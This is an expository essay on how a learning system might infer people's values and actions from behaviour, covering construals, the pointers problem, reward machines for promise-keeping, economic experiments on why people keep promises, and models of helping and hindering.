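Even in the hardest scenario, participants did clearly better than the roughly 0.50 expected from guessing, though 30 percent of them made the same mistake as the simpler learner. Their average preference judgments correlated at 0.970 with those of the learner that inferred construals and at 0.757 with those of the learner that did not. Each correlation is based on only four points, one for each scenario.

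Rane and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that people reason about one another's construals. The experiment shows that most people can do this when prompted. Participants had read that travelers always choose their preferred goal if they think they can reach it, and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. One of the two questions they answered was directly about notches. An observer in a real town has no such instructions and has to think of the unlocked door herself.

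The authors acknowledge a similar limit in their simulations, where they knew in advance which features a demonstrator might overlook and could write the alternatives into the program by hand. Real situations have far more features. In their examples, someone who doesn't apply for financial support because she doesn't know she is eligible has not shown that she doesn't want it, and a shopper who buys an expensive brand without having seen the cheaper one has not shown a taste for expensive brands.

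### How large the mistake can be

The paper also contains a bound on the harm of ignoring construals. It compares two policies that a learner might end up with, one inferred with the demonstrator's construal and one inferred without it, by the value v that each earns in the real environment:

|v_with − v_without| ≤ γ R_max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

Here γ is the discount factor and R_max is the size of the largest reward. The last term measures the mismatch between the world and the demonstrator's picture of it. For each state and move, it adds up the differences between the true and imagined probabilities of each next state, then takes the largest of these sums.

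With γ at 0.9, R_max at 1 and a mismatch of 0.2, the bound is 0.9 ÷ 0.01 × 0.2 = 18. With rewards between −1 and 1, the total discounted reward of any policy lies between −10 and 10, so no two policies can differ by more than 20. The bound therefore rules out only gaps above 18. It is a worst-case limit and does not estimate the usual gap.

For the bakery, the bound is even less informative. The woman is certain that walking into the building will leave her outside, but it actually takes her through. The imagined and true probabilities don't overlap, so the mismatch is 2, its maximum, and the bound is 180, nine times the largest possible gap. With these values of γ and R_max, the bound rules out some possible gaps only if the mismatch is below about 0.22. Rane and colleagues call the bound tight and say that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. The formula allows large errors, but the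 evidence that they occur comes from the grids.

A construal of this kind also covers only part of how a person sees a choice. T̃ models how the world responds to moves, so it can represent a woman who doesn't know about a door. It can't represent a guest who sees an apple as the last one, because she isn't mistaken about where the apple will go. It also can't represent Ruth seeing the delivery of a ladder as keeping her word. To cover these cases, the learner would also need something like Dietrich and List's M, a guess about which properties of the act matter to the person.

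It can be hard to tell whether someone doesn't know about an option or knows about it but thinks it is wrong. Suppose one woman doesn't know that she can reach the bakery through an unlocked building, while another knows the building is unlocked but regards walking through it as trespassing. Both make the same trips. If a friend mentions that the door is unlocked, the first woman will start going to the bakery, but the second will not. If the friend says that the owner welcomes people who cut through, both will go.

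Each such addition gives the learner more ways to explain the same trajectory, on top of the ambiguity that potential shaping already creates. A learner with no limits on construals could infer that the woman loves the restaurant in every neighborhood and went to the bakery only because she thought the restaurant was closed that day. The learner therefore needs a prior over construals. Ho's research suggests one, since it implies that people leave out details that would take up attention and barely improve their plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend assumptions of this type, which treat people as making sensible use of limited time and attention. They suggest, but don't prove, that such assumptions might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result that simplicity alone cannot separate what people want from how badly they plan. Even with these assumptions, a learner would still misjudge a person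 who overlooks something both obvious and important.

### When the learner has no word for it

In the bakery example, the learner knows everything the woman knows and one thing more. Sometimes a person's picture of the world contains things the learner's lacks, and her wants may be about those things. The researcher John Wentworth discussed this case in *The Pointers Problem*, a 2020 essay about machines that try to help people.

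People value things such as trees, friends and other people's happiness, and they never observe these directly. They infer them from patterns of light and sound. Statisticians call a variable that a model includes but nobody observes directly a *latent variable*, and Wentworth argues that human values are functions of the latent variables in human models of the world. In his simplified picture, a person chooses the action a that maximizes

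E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X stands for the variables in her model, most of them latent, u scores them, and E is an average taken with her own beliefs. Although she has to act on her estimate of u, she cares about the thing itself. She may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and she would not be satisfied with merely believing it.

This creates two difficulties for inference from behavior. First, her choices depend only on her estimates, so they don't show what she would want if her estimates were better. Suppose she ranks possible worlds using pictures provided by a machine, and in some of these worlds the pictures don't show a mass killing that took place. She will rank those worlds above ones where newspapers have reported the graves, and the machine may infer that she prefers killings to stay out of the news. Second, as with the man locked in the yard,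 her choices are no evidence of how she values what she can't affect, such as the happiness of people she will never meet.

The hardest cases are wants involving things that don't exist. Suppose a man works the pump every evening to give water to the ghosts of his ancestors. A machine meant to help him can use his model of the world, which will make its predictions worse, or its own model, which has no ghosts and so gives his goal no meaning. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is the question of what in the world, if anything, a person's latent variables correspond to. He thinks it often has an answer. For example, the word "tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien could discover, because examining one tree is a good way to learn about others.

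A learner that only has to explain the man's pumping can avoid much of this. It can include ghosts in its model of his beliefs, as a biographer would, and infer that he pumps to please them, since he can intend this whether or not ghosts exist. The learner would still need the hypothesis that he believes in ghosts, which it cannot get from measurements of the water. What "ghost" corresponds to becomes important when the learner has to do something for him, or predict what he will do if he stops believing.

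Abram Demski, whose earlier essays gave Wentworth the name for the problem, accepts Wentworth's statement of it but thinks a machine should not find the best translation between its concepts and a person's and then impose the result, because the person may not trust it. If the machine believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't, it will make plans that she has good reason to reject, even if it knows exactly what she wants. From her point of view, the best helper would use her beliefs as well as her values. Since people's actual beliefs are often poor, Demski means the beliefs they would endorse on reflection.

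Demski illustrates this with depression, which many psychologists think is a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single condition behind them. Suppose a patient wants to be rid of her depression, and a machine represents all the links between the symptoms but has no variable for depression. The machine would be wrong to aim at convincing her that she has recovered. Demski's test is whether she thinks the machine's judgments track the real thing. She could decide that they track it better than her own do, as she might decide about an excellent psychiatrist's.

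This is a good answer to the worry that a helper must either adopt a person's errors or ignore what she wants. But the machine would have to learn which methods a person trusts and how she would revise her concepts. Her past choices are weak evidence about either. If the man at the pump has built his whole idea of duty around his ancestors, even he may not know what he would want if he learned that there are no ghosts.

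### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that researchers who want machines to act on human values rely too heavily on preferences. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason, so it is a poor guide to what the person would choose, and endorse choosing, when the options are new. In their view, people construct their preferences from reasons, which use concepts such as honesty, helpfulness, beauty and health. Philosophers call these *thick* concepts because they both describe and evaluate, unlike a *thin* concept such as "better", which only evaluates.

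*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values to estimate how common this reliance is. It found that 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79 percent never defined values. The first figure is probably too high, because the reviewers gathered the papers by following citations to four well-known ones, at least three of which are about training models on human preferences or feedback. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often on some questions. For example, pairs of reviewers agreed 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defined values.

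The obvious reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that the reward function can include reasons as features. If a person cares about helpfulness, the learner can score each act for helpfulness and infer how much weight she gives it. They accept that this reply has considerable merit, but make two objections. The first is that many evaluative concepts are not properties that a camera could record. To judge whether an act is helpful, one has to estimate what the other person is trying to do and whether the act brought them closer to doing it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, one has to compare it with what the field already knows.

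This objection shows that the features are hard to compute, but a reward function can use a feature no matter how complicated it is to calculate. The second objection is stronger. A reward function adds everything up into one number, which requires that people can always trade one value against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not regard them as equally good.

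An observer could in principle detect the difference by seeing how she responds to a small bonus for moving. If she sees the two countries as exactly equal, the bonus should be enough to make her move. If she cannot compare them, she may stay as undecided as before. In that second case, a learner of the kind in the previous section would interpret her hesitation as equal rewards for the two countries and wrongly predict that the bonus will make her move.

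Their alternative divides a decision into three stages. The person *evaluates* each option by each of her values separately. She then *commensurates*, combining the evaluations into a ranking and leaving gaps where she can't combine them. Finally, she *decides*, using whatever ranking she has. People may skip the first two stages when they act from habit. A learner could run the three stages in reverse, as inverse planning does with a single reward function.

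A defender of reward functions can answer that the gaps matter less in most situations a learner observes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that people are usually willing to weigh their values against one another within a particular task, so a reward function is a reasonable approximation there. They also acknowledge that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that a practical replacement would have to be compact too. With the three-stage model, a learner has to infer more parts from the same behavior. Suppose Sen's guest takes the last apple one evening. She may no longer think it rude, which would be a change in how she evaluates the act, or she may still think it rude but be too hungry to care, which would be a change in how she weighs rudeness against hunger. A learner who sees only that she took the apple cannot tell which changed.

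Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that decisions alone may not be enough to infer the concepts people use. They propose learning the meanings from language, since a model trained on large amounts of human writing can already roughly predict when people call an act rude, helpful or honest. A learner with that knowledge could include "taking the last one" among its candidate descriptions before observing any dinner parties. But the guest may describe what she did differently from most people, and her description may change by the next morning.

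## Keeping a promise: actions that depend on history and institutions

A witness looks out of a window and sees someone furtively taking letters from a neighbor's mailbox. He may be stealing them or doing the neighbor a favor while she is on vacation. Bierson and Schwenkler, in *What Is the Bearing of Thinking on Doing?*, use this case to show how much a true description of an action can leave open. The man's furtiveness is a clue, but some thieves don't bother to hide and some people prefer to do good unseen. It would help to know whether the neighbor asked him to collect the mail and whether he intends to give her all of it. But she would have asked before the witness looked out, and he would hand over the letters after the witness had left the window.

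Anscombe thought it absurd to deny that "A and B got married" reports an event in the public world, and Bierson and Schwenkler agree. On their view, the witness saw a theft or saw a favor, but couldn't tell which. On the opposing view, the witness saw only a body and some paper moving, and people's thoughts and the law add the theft or the favor. On either view, a learner with a camera, like the witness, needs facts from outside the recording to tell which it was.

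### What the grocer is owed

In *On Brute Facts*, Anscombe (1958) describes a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer. He delivers them and sends a bill, so she owes him money. Anscombe argues that, in the context of our institutions, the debt consists in these facts and no others, whereas a follower of Hume might say that the order, the delivery and the bill are matters of fact but the debt is not. The statement "I owe the grocer" requires these institutions as background but does not describe them, just as someone who says that she gave a friend a shilling is not describing the currency.

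Bierson and Schwenkler write this as a function:

f_customary norms of exchange(I requested £4 worth of potatoes, and the grocer delivered them and sent me a bill) = I owe the grocer £4

The debt depends on the circumstances inside the brackets, and they call this *circumstantial* dependency. It also depends on the norms that classify those circumstances, represented by f, and they call this *classificatory* dependency. There would be no debt if the grocer had delivered nothing, or if he had delivered the potatoes in a society where food prices are only suggested donations. Likewise, when Goldman's driver signals a turn by putting out an arm, the signal depends on a rule as well as on the arm movement.

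The result of one function can be an input to another. Suppose Nora tells her neighbor Tom on Monday that she will bring in his mail by six o'clock on Friday, and she does so on Wednesday. Two functions take us from these events to a kept promise:

f_promising(Nora told Tom she would bring in his mail by Friday at six, and he accepted) = Nora owes it to Tom to bring in his mail by then

f_keeping(Nora owes it to Tom to bring in his mail by then, and she brought it in on Wednesday) = Nora kept her promise

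Separating the functions makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks that a casual "sure" is not a promise disputes the first function, while someone who agrees that Nora promised but thinks that sending her son would not have counted as keeping her word disputes the second.

Anscombe calls one fact *brute* relative to another when the second holds in virtue of the first. The grocer's leaving potatoes at the house is brute relative to his supplying them. His supplying them is brute relative to the customer's owing him money, and her owing him money is brute relative to her being solvent. So the same fact can be brute relative to one description and not to another. An engineer who wants to give a learner "just the facts" still has to choose a level of description, and a record of where the letters are is at too low a level to include any debts or promises.

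### Why the list of exceptions has no end

Even with our institutions in place, an order, a delivery and a bill don't guarantee a debt. Anscombe imagines that the customer and the grocer are acting in an amateur film. The customer orders potatoes, the grocer delivers them with a bill, and she eats them afterwards because he doesn't care what happens to them, but she owes him nothing. In a real sale, she would still owe the money even if she lost all her property, went to prison and couldn't pay.

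Anscombe argues that we cannot write all the exceptions into the definition, using the simpler description "the grocer supplied me with potatoes". Normally it is enough that he left them at her house. But if he had arranged for someone else to take them away soon afterwards, he would not have supplied her. For every special context, we can suppose a further one that changes its significance. Perhaps the film's director had agreed that the grocer would charge for his props, in which case somebody owes him money after all. The only complete definition would be "leaving potatoes at the house in the absence of anything that would stop this from counting as supplying them", which hardly explains anything.

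Promises have the same problem. Nora's words would not bind her if she were reading from a script, or if Tom had threatened her. But she might make a real promise by quoting a line from a script as a joke they both understand.

Anscombe does not conclude that we can never know whether a debt exists. Exceptions are usually absent, and usually easy to discover when present, so nobody needs to look for one without a reason. A learner could likewise treat Nora's words as a promise by default, assign a small probability to something unusual going on, and raise that probability if it saw a script in her hand. Like people, it would still make mistakes when it didn't recognize the sign of an exception.

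The exceptions also include facts about what Nora understood. Bierson and Schwenkler, following Anscombe, point out that different actions require different kinds of knowledge. A person can kick a stone without knowing it. A thief has to know that she is taking someone else's property, so a traveler who picks up the wrong suitcase by mistake is not stealing it. The thief need not think of what she is doing as stealing, however. Nobody can promise or marry without knowing it. If a groom believes that the ceremony is a rehearsal, he does not get married. He has to understand the obligations he is taking on, even if he doesn't have the word "marriage".

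Someone who says "I didn't know I was doing that" about kicking a stone admits to the kick but denies that it was intentional, whereas someone who says it about a promise denies having promised at all. Other people may not believe her, and may hold her to her words anyway. A learner that uses the words "I promise" to detect promises therefore has good evidence of one, but the words are only part of what makes it a promise.

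### Making and acting

Aristotle distinguished *making* from *acting* in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Making aims at a product separate from the activity, as building aims at a house. Acting, in his sense, aims at acting well rather than at a separate product. We can judge a house without knowing who built it or why, but we cannot tell whether Nora acted well by inspecting what she leaves on Tom's kitchen table.

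If Nora promises to build Tom a shed and then builds it, she both produces a result and keeps a promise. But either can happen without the other. Suppose she promises to bring in Tom's mail and does so, but a burst pipe soaks it an hour later. She has kept her promise, but if her aim was for Tom to have dry letters, she has failed. If another neighbor brings the mail in first, Tom has dry letters, but Nora has not done what she promised.

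A learner can often represent the goal of producing a result by rewarding a state of the world, such as a finished shed or a full tank. The goal of keeping a promise is harder to represent because the learner has to score an act by its relation to the earlier act of promising.

### A reward without a memory

The difficulty depends on what the learner's state contains. Suppose it records only where Nora and the mail are. If she brings in the mail on Wednesday, the recorded trajectory is the same whether or not she promised on Monday to do it, so every reward function over these states gives the same total to a week with the promise and a week without it.

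Hearing Nora make the promise is not enough for the learner. Suppose the state on Monday includes what she is saying, but later states do not include any record of it. Let p be the amount that promising adds to the week's total reward, and d the amount that bringing in the mail adds. If we set the total for a week in which she does neither to 0, the totals are as follows.

| | Leaves the mail | Brings it in |
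|---|---|---|
| Made no promise | 0 | d |
| Promised | p | p + d |

Now suppose Nora cares about her promises in two modest ways. She thinks that breaking a promise is worse than never having made it, so p < 0. She also thinks that keeping a promise is at least as good as running the same errand without having promised, so p + d ≥ d, which means p ≥ 0. No value of p satisfies both conditions, whatever d is.

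The remedy is to add a record of the promise to the state. A *finite automaton* can keep this record. It is a device that is always in one of a fixed number of conditions and moves between them when certain events occur. For Nora's promise, five conditions are enough.

| Current condition | Nora promises | Nora brings in the mail | Friday at six passes | Tom releases her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Promised | No promise | No promise | No promise |
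| Promised | Promised | Kept | Broken | Released |
| Kept, broken or released | No change | No change | No change | No change |

Here are two weeks that end with the same mail on the same table and Nora at home.

| | First week | Condition | Second week | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Nora promises Tom to bring in his mail | Promised | Nora and Tom discuss the weather | No promise |
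| Wednesday | She brings it in | Kept | She brings it in | No promise |
| Friday at six | The deadline passes | Kept | The deadline passes | No promise |

If the learner gives 1 point when the condition changes from "promised" to "kept" and −1 when it changes from "promised" to "broken", the first week earns 1 and the second earns 0. A week in which she promised and left the mail in the box would earn −1. This meets both of Nora's conditions, because the points for bringing in the mail now depend on whether she promised.

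The record also improves prediction. Suppose that every other week Nora promises to bring in the mail, and that she brings it in 90 percent of the weeks when she has promised and 20 percent of the weeks when she has not. A learner that has no record of Monday's conversation will predict a 55 percent chance every Wednesday, which is too low in the weeks when she has promised and too high in the others.

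### What Markov rewards cannot express

A reward function is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and move (and perhaps the next state), not on what happened before. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they proved that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

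The clearest example in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" has two states and two possible moves, and the task is to make each move in exactly one of the states. A promise can have the same structure, as when Nora promises to bring wine to one of Tom's two dinners and dessert to the other, in whichever order she likes. A reward function for this promise must score wine then dessert higher than wine both times, so dessert must be worth more than wine at the second dinner. But it must also score dessert then wine higher than dessert both times, so wine must be worth more than dessert at the second dinner. No reward function can satisfy both requirements if the state includes only which dinner it is, but the task is easy to express if the state also includes what she brought to the first dinner.

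Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that take a task and an environment and either produce a suitable reward function or report correctly that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm uses linear programming to look for rewards that make all of them equally good and better than any policy outside the set that differs from one of them by one move in one state. They tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 per setting, in small simulated environments that typically had four states and three moves. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed with a reward function, and the proportion that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not much like the tasks people care about, so these proportions don't show how common the problem is in practice.

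*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds conditions for deciding directly whether a Markov reward can express certain rankings of policies, including rankings based on several objectives or on attitudes to risk.

These results don't show that rewards can't represent promises. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that Abel and colleagues start from states sufficient to predict what will happen next, and ask what a reward defined on those states can express. A state can be sufficient for prediction but not for stating a goal. For example, whether Nora keeps a promise depends on what she said on Monday, but a physicist could leave her words out of the state because they don't affect the letter's path from the box to the table.

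### Reward machines and temporal logic

Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. An automaton avoids this growth by storing only what matters for the task. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues developed this idea as the *reward machine*, an automaton that outputs a reward with each change of condition, as in Nora's case. If s is the ordinary state and u is the automaton's current condition, the reward is Markov in the pair (s, u), so the learner can use the usual planning and inference methods.

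The pair can still have many values. Ten promises like Nora's, each with five possible conditions, have 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million. An engineer would do better to run ten small automata side by side, which works as long as the promises don't interact. The machine also needs a detector for events such as "Nora promises." That detector has to do the same job as the function f_promising, so it has to handle the same endless list of exceptions.

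Some researchers specify such tasks with *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how events follow one another. In this notation, G means "always", and "φ U ψ" means that φ stays true until ψ happens, and that ψ does happen. The rule against breaking a promise of this kind is

G(promise → (¬deadline U (delivered ∨ released)))

That is, whenever Nora promises, the deadline does not pass before she has delivered the mail or obtained a release. The formula is also true of a week in which she makes no promise, since there is none to break. It can therefore identify broken promises, but it can't distinguish a week with a kept promise from a week with no promise. To do that, the engineer has to add a clause requiring that she made a promise.

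A learner can infer a formula from demonstrations by Bayesian inverse planning, with candidate formulas in place of reward functions. Suppose one hypothesis is that Nora follows the formula above, bringing in the mail with probability 0.9 after promising and 0.2 otherwise. The other is that she brings it in with probability 0.2 whether or not she has promised. Each week in which she promises and then brings in the mail multiplies the odds in favor of the formula by 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5, and two such weeks multiply them by about 20. Twenty weeks without a promise leave the odds unchanged, although the formula is true in all of them, so counting the weeks in which a formula is true would not be enough.

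If nobody has told the learner which Monday conversations contain promises, it may still discover that Nora behaves in two ways on Wednesdays, depending on something that happened earlier in the week. It could then build an automaton with two conditions and predict her trips well. But nothing in her trips would show that one condition means "promised". If Tom always asks for her help when he is going away, "Tom said he would be away" fits just as well. To tell these readings apart, the learner needs a week in which Tom says he is going away and Nora promises nothing.

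### Doing it because she promised

Even if the learner has the right automaton and the information that Nora promised, it still records "kept" on three Wednesdays when she acts for different reasons. On one, she brings in the mail because she gave her word. On another, she has forgotten the promise and brings it in because the box is overflowing. On the third, she doesn't care about her word as such, but she knows that Tom is counting on her and doesn't want to let him down.

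Aristotle would not have considered these equally good examples of acting. In Book II of the *Ethics*, he says that a product of craft only has to be good in itself, whereas a just act is done justly only if the agent knows what she is doing and chooses it for its own sake. Whether or not we accept his standard, the difference affects what Nora will do when circumstances change.

Economists have tried to separate the second and third kinds of motive from the first, starting with an experiment in *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006). Player A could end the game at once, which gave each player $5 in one version, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either keep $14 and leave A nothing, or roll a die. Rolling gave B $10 and gave A $12, unless the die showed a 1, in which case A got nothing. If A got nothing, A couldn't tell whether B had kept the $14 or rolled a 1.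 In some sessions, B could send A a written message before the game began.

Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people keep promises because they feel guilty when they disappoint someone. Let τ be the probability that B thinks A assigns to B's rolling. A who expects a roll for certain expects $10 on average, so in B's eyes A expects 10τ. If γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt, keeping the $14 is worth 14 − 10γτ to B, and B will roll if

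14 − 10γτ < 10

With γ at 0.6, B will keep the money if τ is 0.5, since 14 − 3 = 11, but will roll if τ is 0.8, since 14 − 4.8 = 9.2. On this account, a promise makes B more willing to roll by raising τ.

The results fitted the account. Players who believed that more was expected of them were more likely to roll, and players believed this more strongly and rolled more often when they could send messages. But promises and expectations rose together, so a simple preference for keeping one's word would have produced the same results. The intention to roll could also produce the belief, since people who intend to roll may think that others can predict it.

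### Switching partners

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the promise from the expectation. He ran six sessions in Jena, Germany, with 32 students in each. In every round, two students exchanged short messages, and most promised to roll if they got the chance. A computer then chose one of them as the *dictator*, the player who makes the decision. The other student, the *recipient*, could not end the game. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier game, but in euros.

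Before the dictators decided, Vanberg gave half of them a new recipient from another pair. He told the dictators about the switch and let them read their new recipient's earlier conversation, which they did in 96 percent of cases. He did not tell the recipients, so those who had received a promise expected just as much whether or not they had been switched, and the dictators knew this. If dictators only want to avoid disappointing people, they should roll as often for recipients who were promised a roll by someone else as for those they promised themselves, but if they want to keep their word, they should roll more often for the recipients they promised themselves.

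The table shows the results for dictators who had promised to roll. The middle column gives their average estimate, from 0 to 1, of how confident the recipient was that they would roll.

| Recipient | Expectation the dictator attributed to the recipient | Dictators who rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The person the dictator had promised | 0.80 | 73% |
| A new person, with a promise from someone else | 0.76 | 54% |
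| A new person, with no promise | 0.62 | 52% |

The difference between 73 and 54 percent was statistically significant, but the small difference in expectations between those two rows was not. Between the second and third rows, the expectation fell significantly but the dictators' behavior barely changed. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping promises for its own sake. He noted that guilt may still be involved, since someone can feel guilty about breaking her word as well as about disappointing another person. The experiment tests which of these matters.

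This is a counterfactual test on groups of people, and it is a strong one because the computer chose at random whom to switch. Its results are less conclusive about any one person. Suppose the switched dictators show what the others would have done without a promise of their own to keep. Then out of every 100 dictators who promised, about 73 rolled, and about 54 would have rolled without having promised. The promise therefore made the difference for at least 19 of the 73. It could have made the difference for as many as 46, if having promised put off some people who would have rolled for a stranger. An observer who sees one dictator keep a promise can conclude only that the probability that the promise made the difference is between about a quarter and a little over three fifths.

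A generous dictator may roll because she promised, even if she would have found another reason to roll had she not promised. Similarly, Larry went to Gus for a haircut, although he would otherwise have gone for the soda.

### Do expectations matter too?

In Vanberg's experiment, expectations changed independently of the dictator's own promise only for dictators who had been separated from the person they had promised. Perhaps people care about disappointing someone only when they created the expectation themselves. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, tested this by keeping partners together and varying how much the recipient could expect.

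Their 280 participants were students in Los Angeles. A dictator sent a message, and the recipient decided whether to stay in the game. A random device then determined whether the dictator could give anything. The chance that she could was 5 in 6 with the reliable device and 1 in 6 with the unreliable one. By the time the dictator decided, both players knew which device was in use, but only she knew whether she could give. A recipient who trusted her to give the full $12 would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one. The dictator's promise was the same in both cases, since she had made it before either player knew the device.

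When they were able to give, dictators who had promised gave an average of $7.08 with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one, a statistically significant difference. The difference was not significant among dictators who had sent no message or a message without a promise. Ederer and Stremitzer call this *conditional guilt aversion*, meaning that people mind disappointing an expectation if their own promise supports it.

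The effect of 60 cents is small, and each dictator stated what she would give with both devices, which may have encouraged some to give two different answers. It is less certain that the effect depends on having promised than that the effect exists, because the dictators chose whether to promise, and those who did may simply have been people who care more about others' expectations. Those who promised gave $2.16 more on average than those who did not, but that figure combines the effect of the promise with other differences between the two groups.

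Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, varied both factors in one experiment with 192 students in Rome. They used Vanberg's switching design but told players the chance of a switch, which was either 25 or 75 percent. Recipients who had been given a promise expected more when a switch was unlikely, and dictators anticipated this. All the dictators in the table had made a promise.

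| Chance of a switch | Recipients' expectations | Rolled for the person they had promised | Rolled for a new person with someone else's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Higher | 51% | 47% |
| 75% | Lower | 58% | 28% |

Higher expectations did not make dictators more likely to keep their own promises (51 percent did, against 58 percent with lower expectations, and the difference was not significant). Having made the promise themselves had a large effect when a switch was likely (58 percent against 28), but no significant effect when a switch was unlikely (51 against 47). Expectations did seem to affect dictators whose new partner had a promise from someone else, a case in which Vanberg had found no effect. Some of these percentages come from small groups, one with 47 decisions, so the pattern may not be reliable.

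The wording of a promise may also matter. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced free-form messages with a single ready-made promise that players could send or withhold. These bare promises were much less effective, and players behaved much as they did when they could send no message at all. Perhaps choosing a ready-made sentence felt less like giving one's word. If so, an automaton that enters the "promised" state whenever it detects the right sentence would count some promises that the players did not take seriously.

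Together, these experiments give stronger evidence that people prefer to keep their own word than that they care about the other person's expectations, but they don't rule out either motive. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) reports evidence for three separate motives, including a sense of duty that doesn't depend on what the other person expects. A learner's hypotheses should therefore include several reasons for keeping a promise, and combinations of those reasons.

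To find out which reasons Nora acts on, the learner could look for weeks in which they would lead her to do different things. Suppose Tom forgets that she promised, and she knows he has forgotten. If she cares about her word, she will still bring in the mail, but if she cares only about not disappointing him, she no longer has a reason to. Or suppose Tom tells her not to bother, but she can see he still hopes she will. The promise no longer binds her, so if she brings in the mail anyway, his hopes are a better explanation than her word. The learner can use either week as evidence only if it can estimate what Nora thinks Tom expects, which is not among the automaton's five conditions.

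## Helping: actions defined by another person's goals

Nora promised a particular errand, so anyone who knew about the promise knew what would count as keeping it. If she had instead decided to help Tom while he was away, an observer would have to find out what Tom wanted before knowing what would count as helping. Bringing in his mail helps him if he wants the letters kept dry, but not if his sister is driving over on Thursday to collect them from the box.

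All cases of helping share a relation between one person's action and another person's goal. They have no typical movement or result. One person helps by pushing a car, another by standing aside, and another by keeping quiet. The same push that frees one driver from a snowdrift may damage the car of another driver who was waiting for a tow truck. A learner that looks for helping in the positions of bodies and objects will therefore find no feature there that all cases share.

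### A reward that contains another reward

Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, turned this relation into a reward function. Suppose Ana can bring Sam a drink. In their model, her reward is

R_Ana(s, a) = ρ E[R_Sam(s, b)] − c(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is Ana's move, b is Sam's, and c is what her move costs her. R_Sam is Sam's reward function. Ana doesn't know exactly what Sam will do, so E averages over his possible moves, using her model of how he plans. The number ρ sets how much she cares about his reward compared with her costs. It is positive for someone who wants to help and negative for someone who wants to hinder.

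Suppose the drink Sam wants is worth 2 to him, and the effort of bringing it lowers Ana's utility by 1. If ρ is 1, bringing the drink is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to her, so she brings it. If ρ is 0.3, bringing it is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so she doesn't. If ρ is −1, she would gain 1 by walking over and taking the drink away from him.

Neither tea nor coffee appears in the formula. If Sam's tastes change, R_Sam changes, and so does Ana's best action. Her behavior depends only on the product of ρ and R_Sam, so it can't show whether she cares a lot about a weak preference of Sam's or a little about a strong one. To tell these apart, the learner needs evidence about Sam, such as how far he would walk to get the drink himself.

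### Helping and hindering in a maze

Ullman and colleagues tested the model on 20 adults, who watched two agents move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The Small agent wanted to reach one of these, and about 40 percent of its moves failed. The Large agent's moves never failed, and it could push the Small agent and, in half the scenarios, a boulder. Participants had to choose which of four goals the Large agent had: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping the Small agent, or hindering it. They weren't told which object the Small agent wanted to reach.

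Participants watched 24 scenarios of 16 frames each and judged each one at three stopping points and again at the end, for a total of 96 judgments. In one scenario, the Large agent moved a boulder out of the Small agent's way and then pushed it onto the flower. In another, the Large agent passed over both the flower and the tree, so it might have wanted either. When it then stepped back into the Small agent's path, participants took this as strong evidence of hindering.

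The rival model used only visual cues, ten in all, including how far the Large agent had just moved, how near it was to the Small agent, and how far each agent was from the flower and the tree. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' judgments.

| Goal of the Large agent | Inverse planning | Visual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
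| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The cue model did slightly better on the flower and the tree. It could also detect that the Large agent had some social goal, but it often gave helping and hindering about equal probability when participants were sure which it was. This is probably because none of its ten cues records which object the Small agent wants. A push toward the flower helps the Small agent if it wants the flower but hinders it if it wants the tree.

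The overall correlations were closer, at 0.83 for inverse planning and 0.77 for the cues. But Ullman and colleagues had fitted the cue model directly to the participants' judgments, which gave it an advantage. When they fitted it only to scenarios without a boulder and tested it on those with one, its correlation fell to 0.42, and when they did the reverse, it was 0.36. A rule about distances that works in one set of mazes doesn't work well in a set where helping takes a different form.

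Participants sometimes inferred helping when the inverse planning model did not. In one scenario, the Small agent had almost reached the flower when the Large agent came up from behind, nudged it one step closer, and went off to the tree. Participants called this helping. Under the model, the nudge was not evidence of helping, because the Small agent would soon have reached the flower anyway and the Large agent could have avoided the effort. The formula also implies that nobody helps with a hopeless project, because it has no expected reward, but Ullman and colleagues acknowledge that people often do.

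### Infants and the hill

Their maze was partly a response to a 2007 experiment in which Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden circle with eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. One shape then pushed the climber up from below, and another pushed it back down. When an experimenter offered the infants both shapes, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

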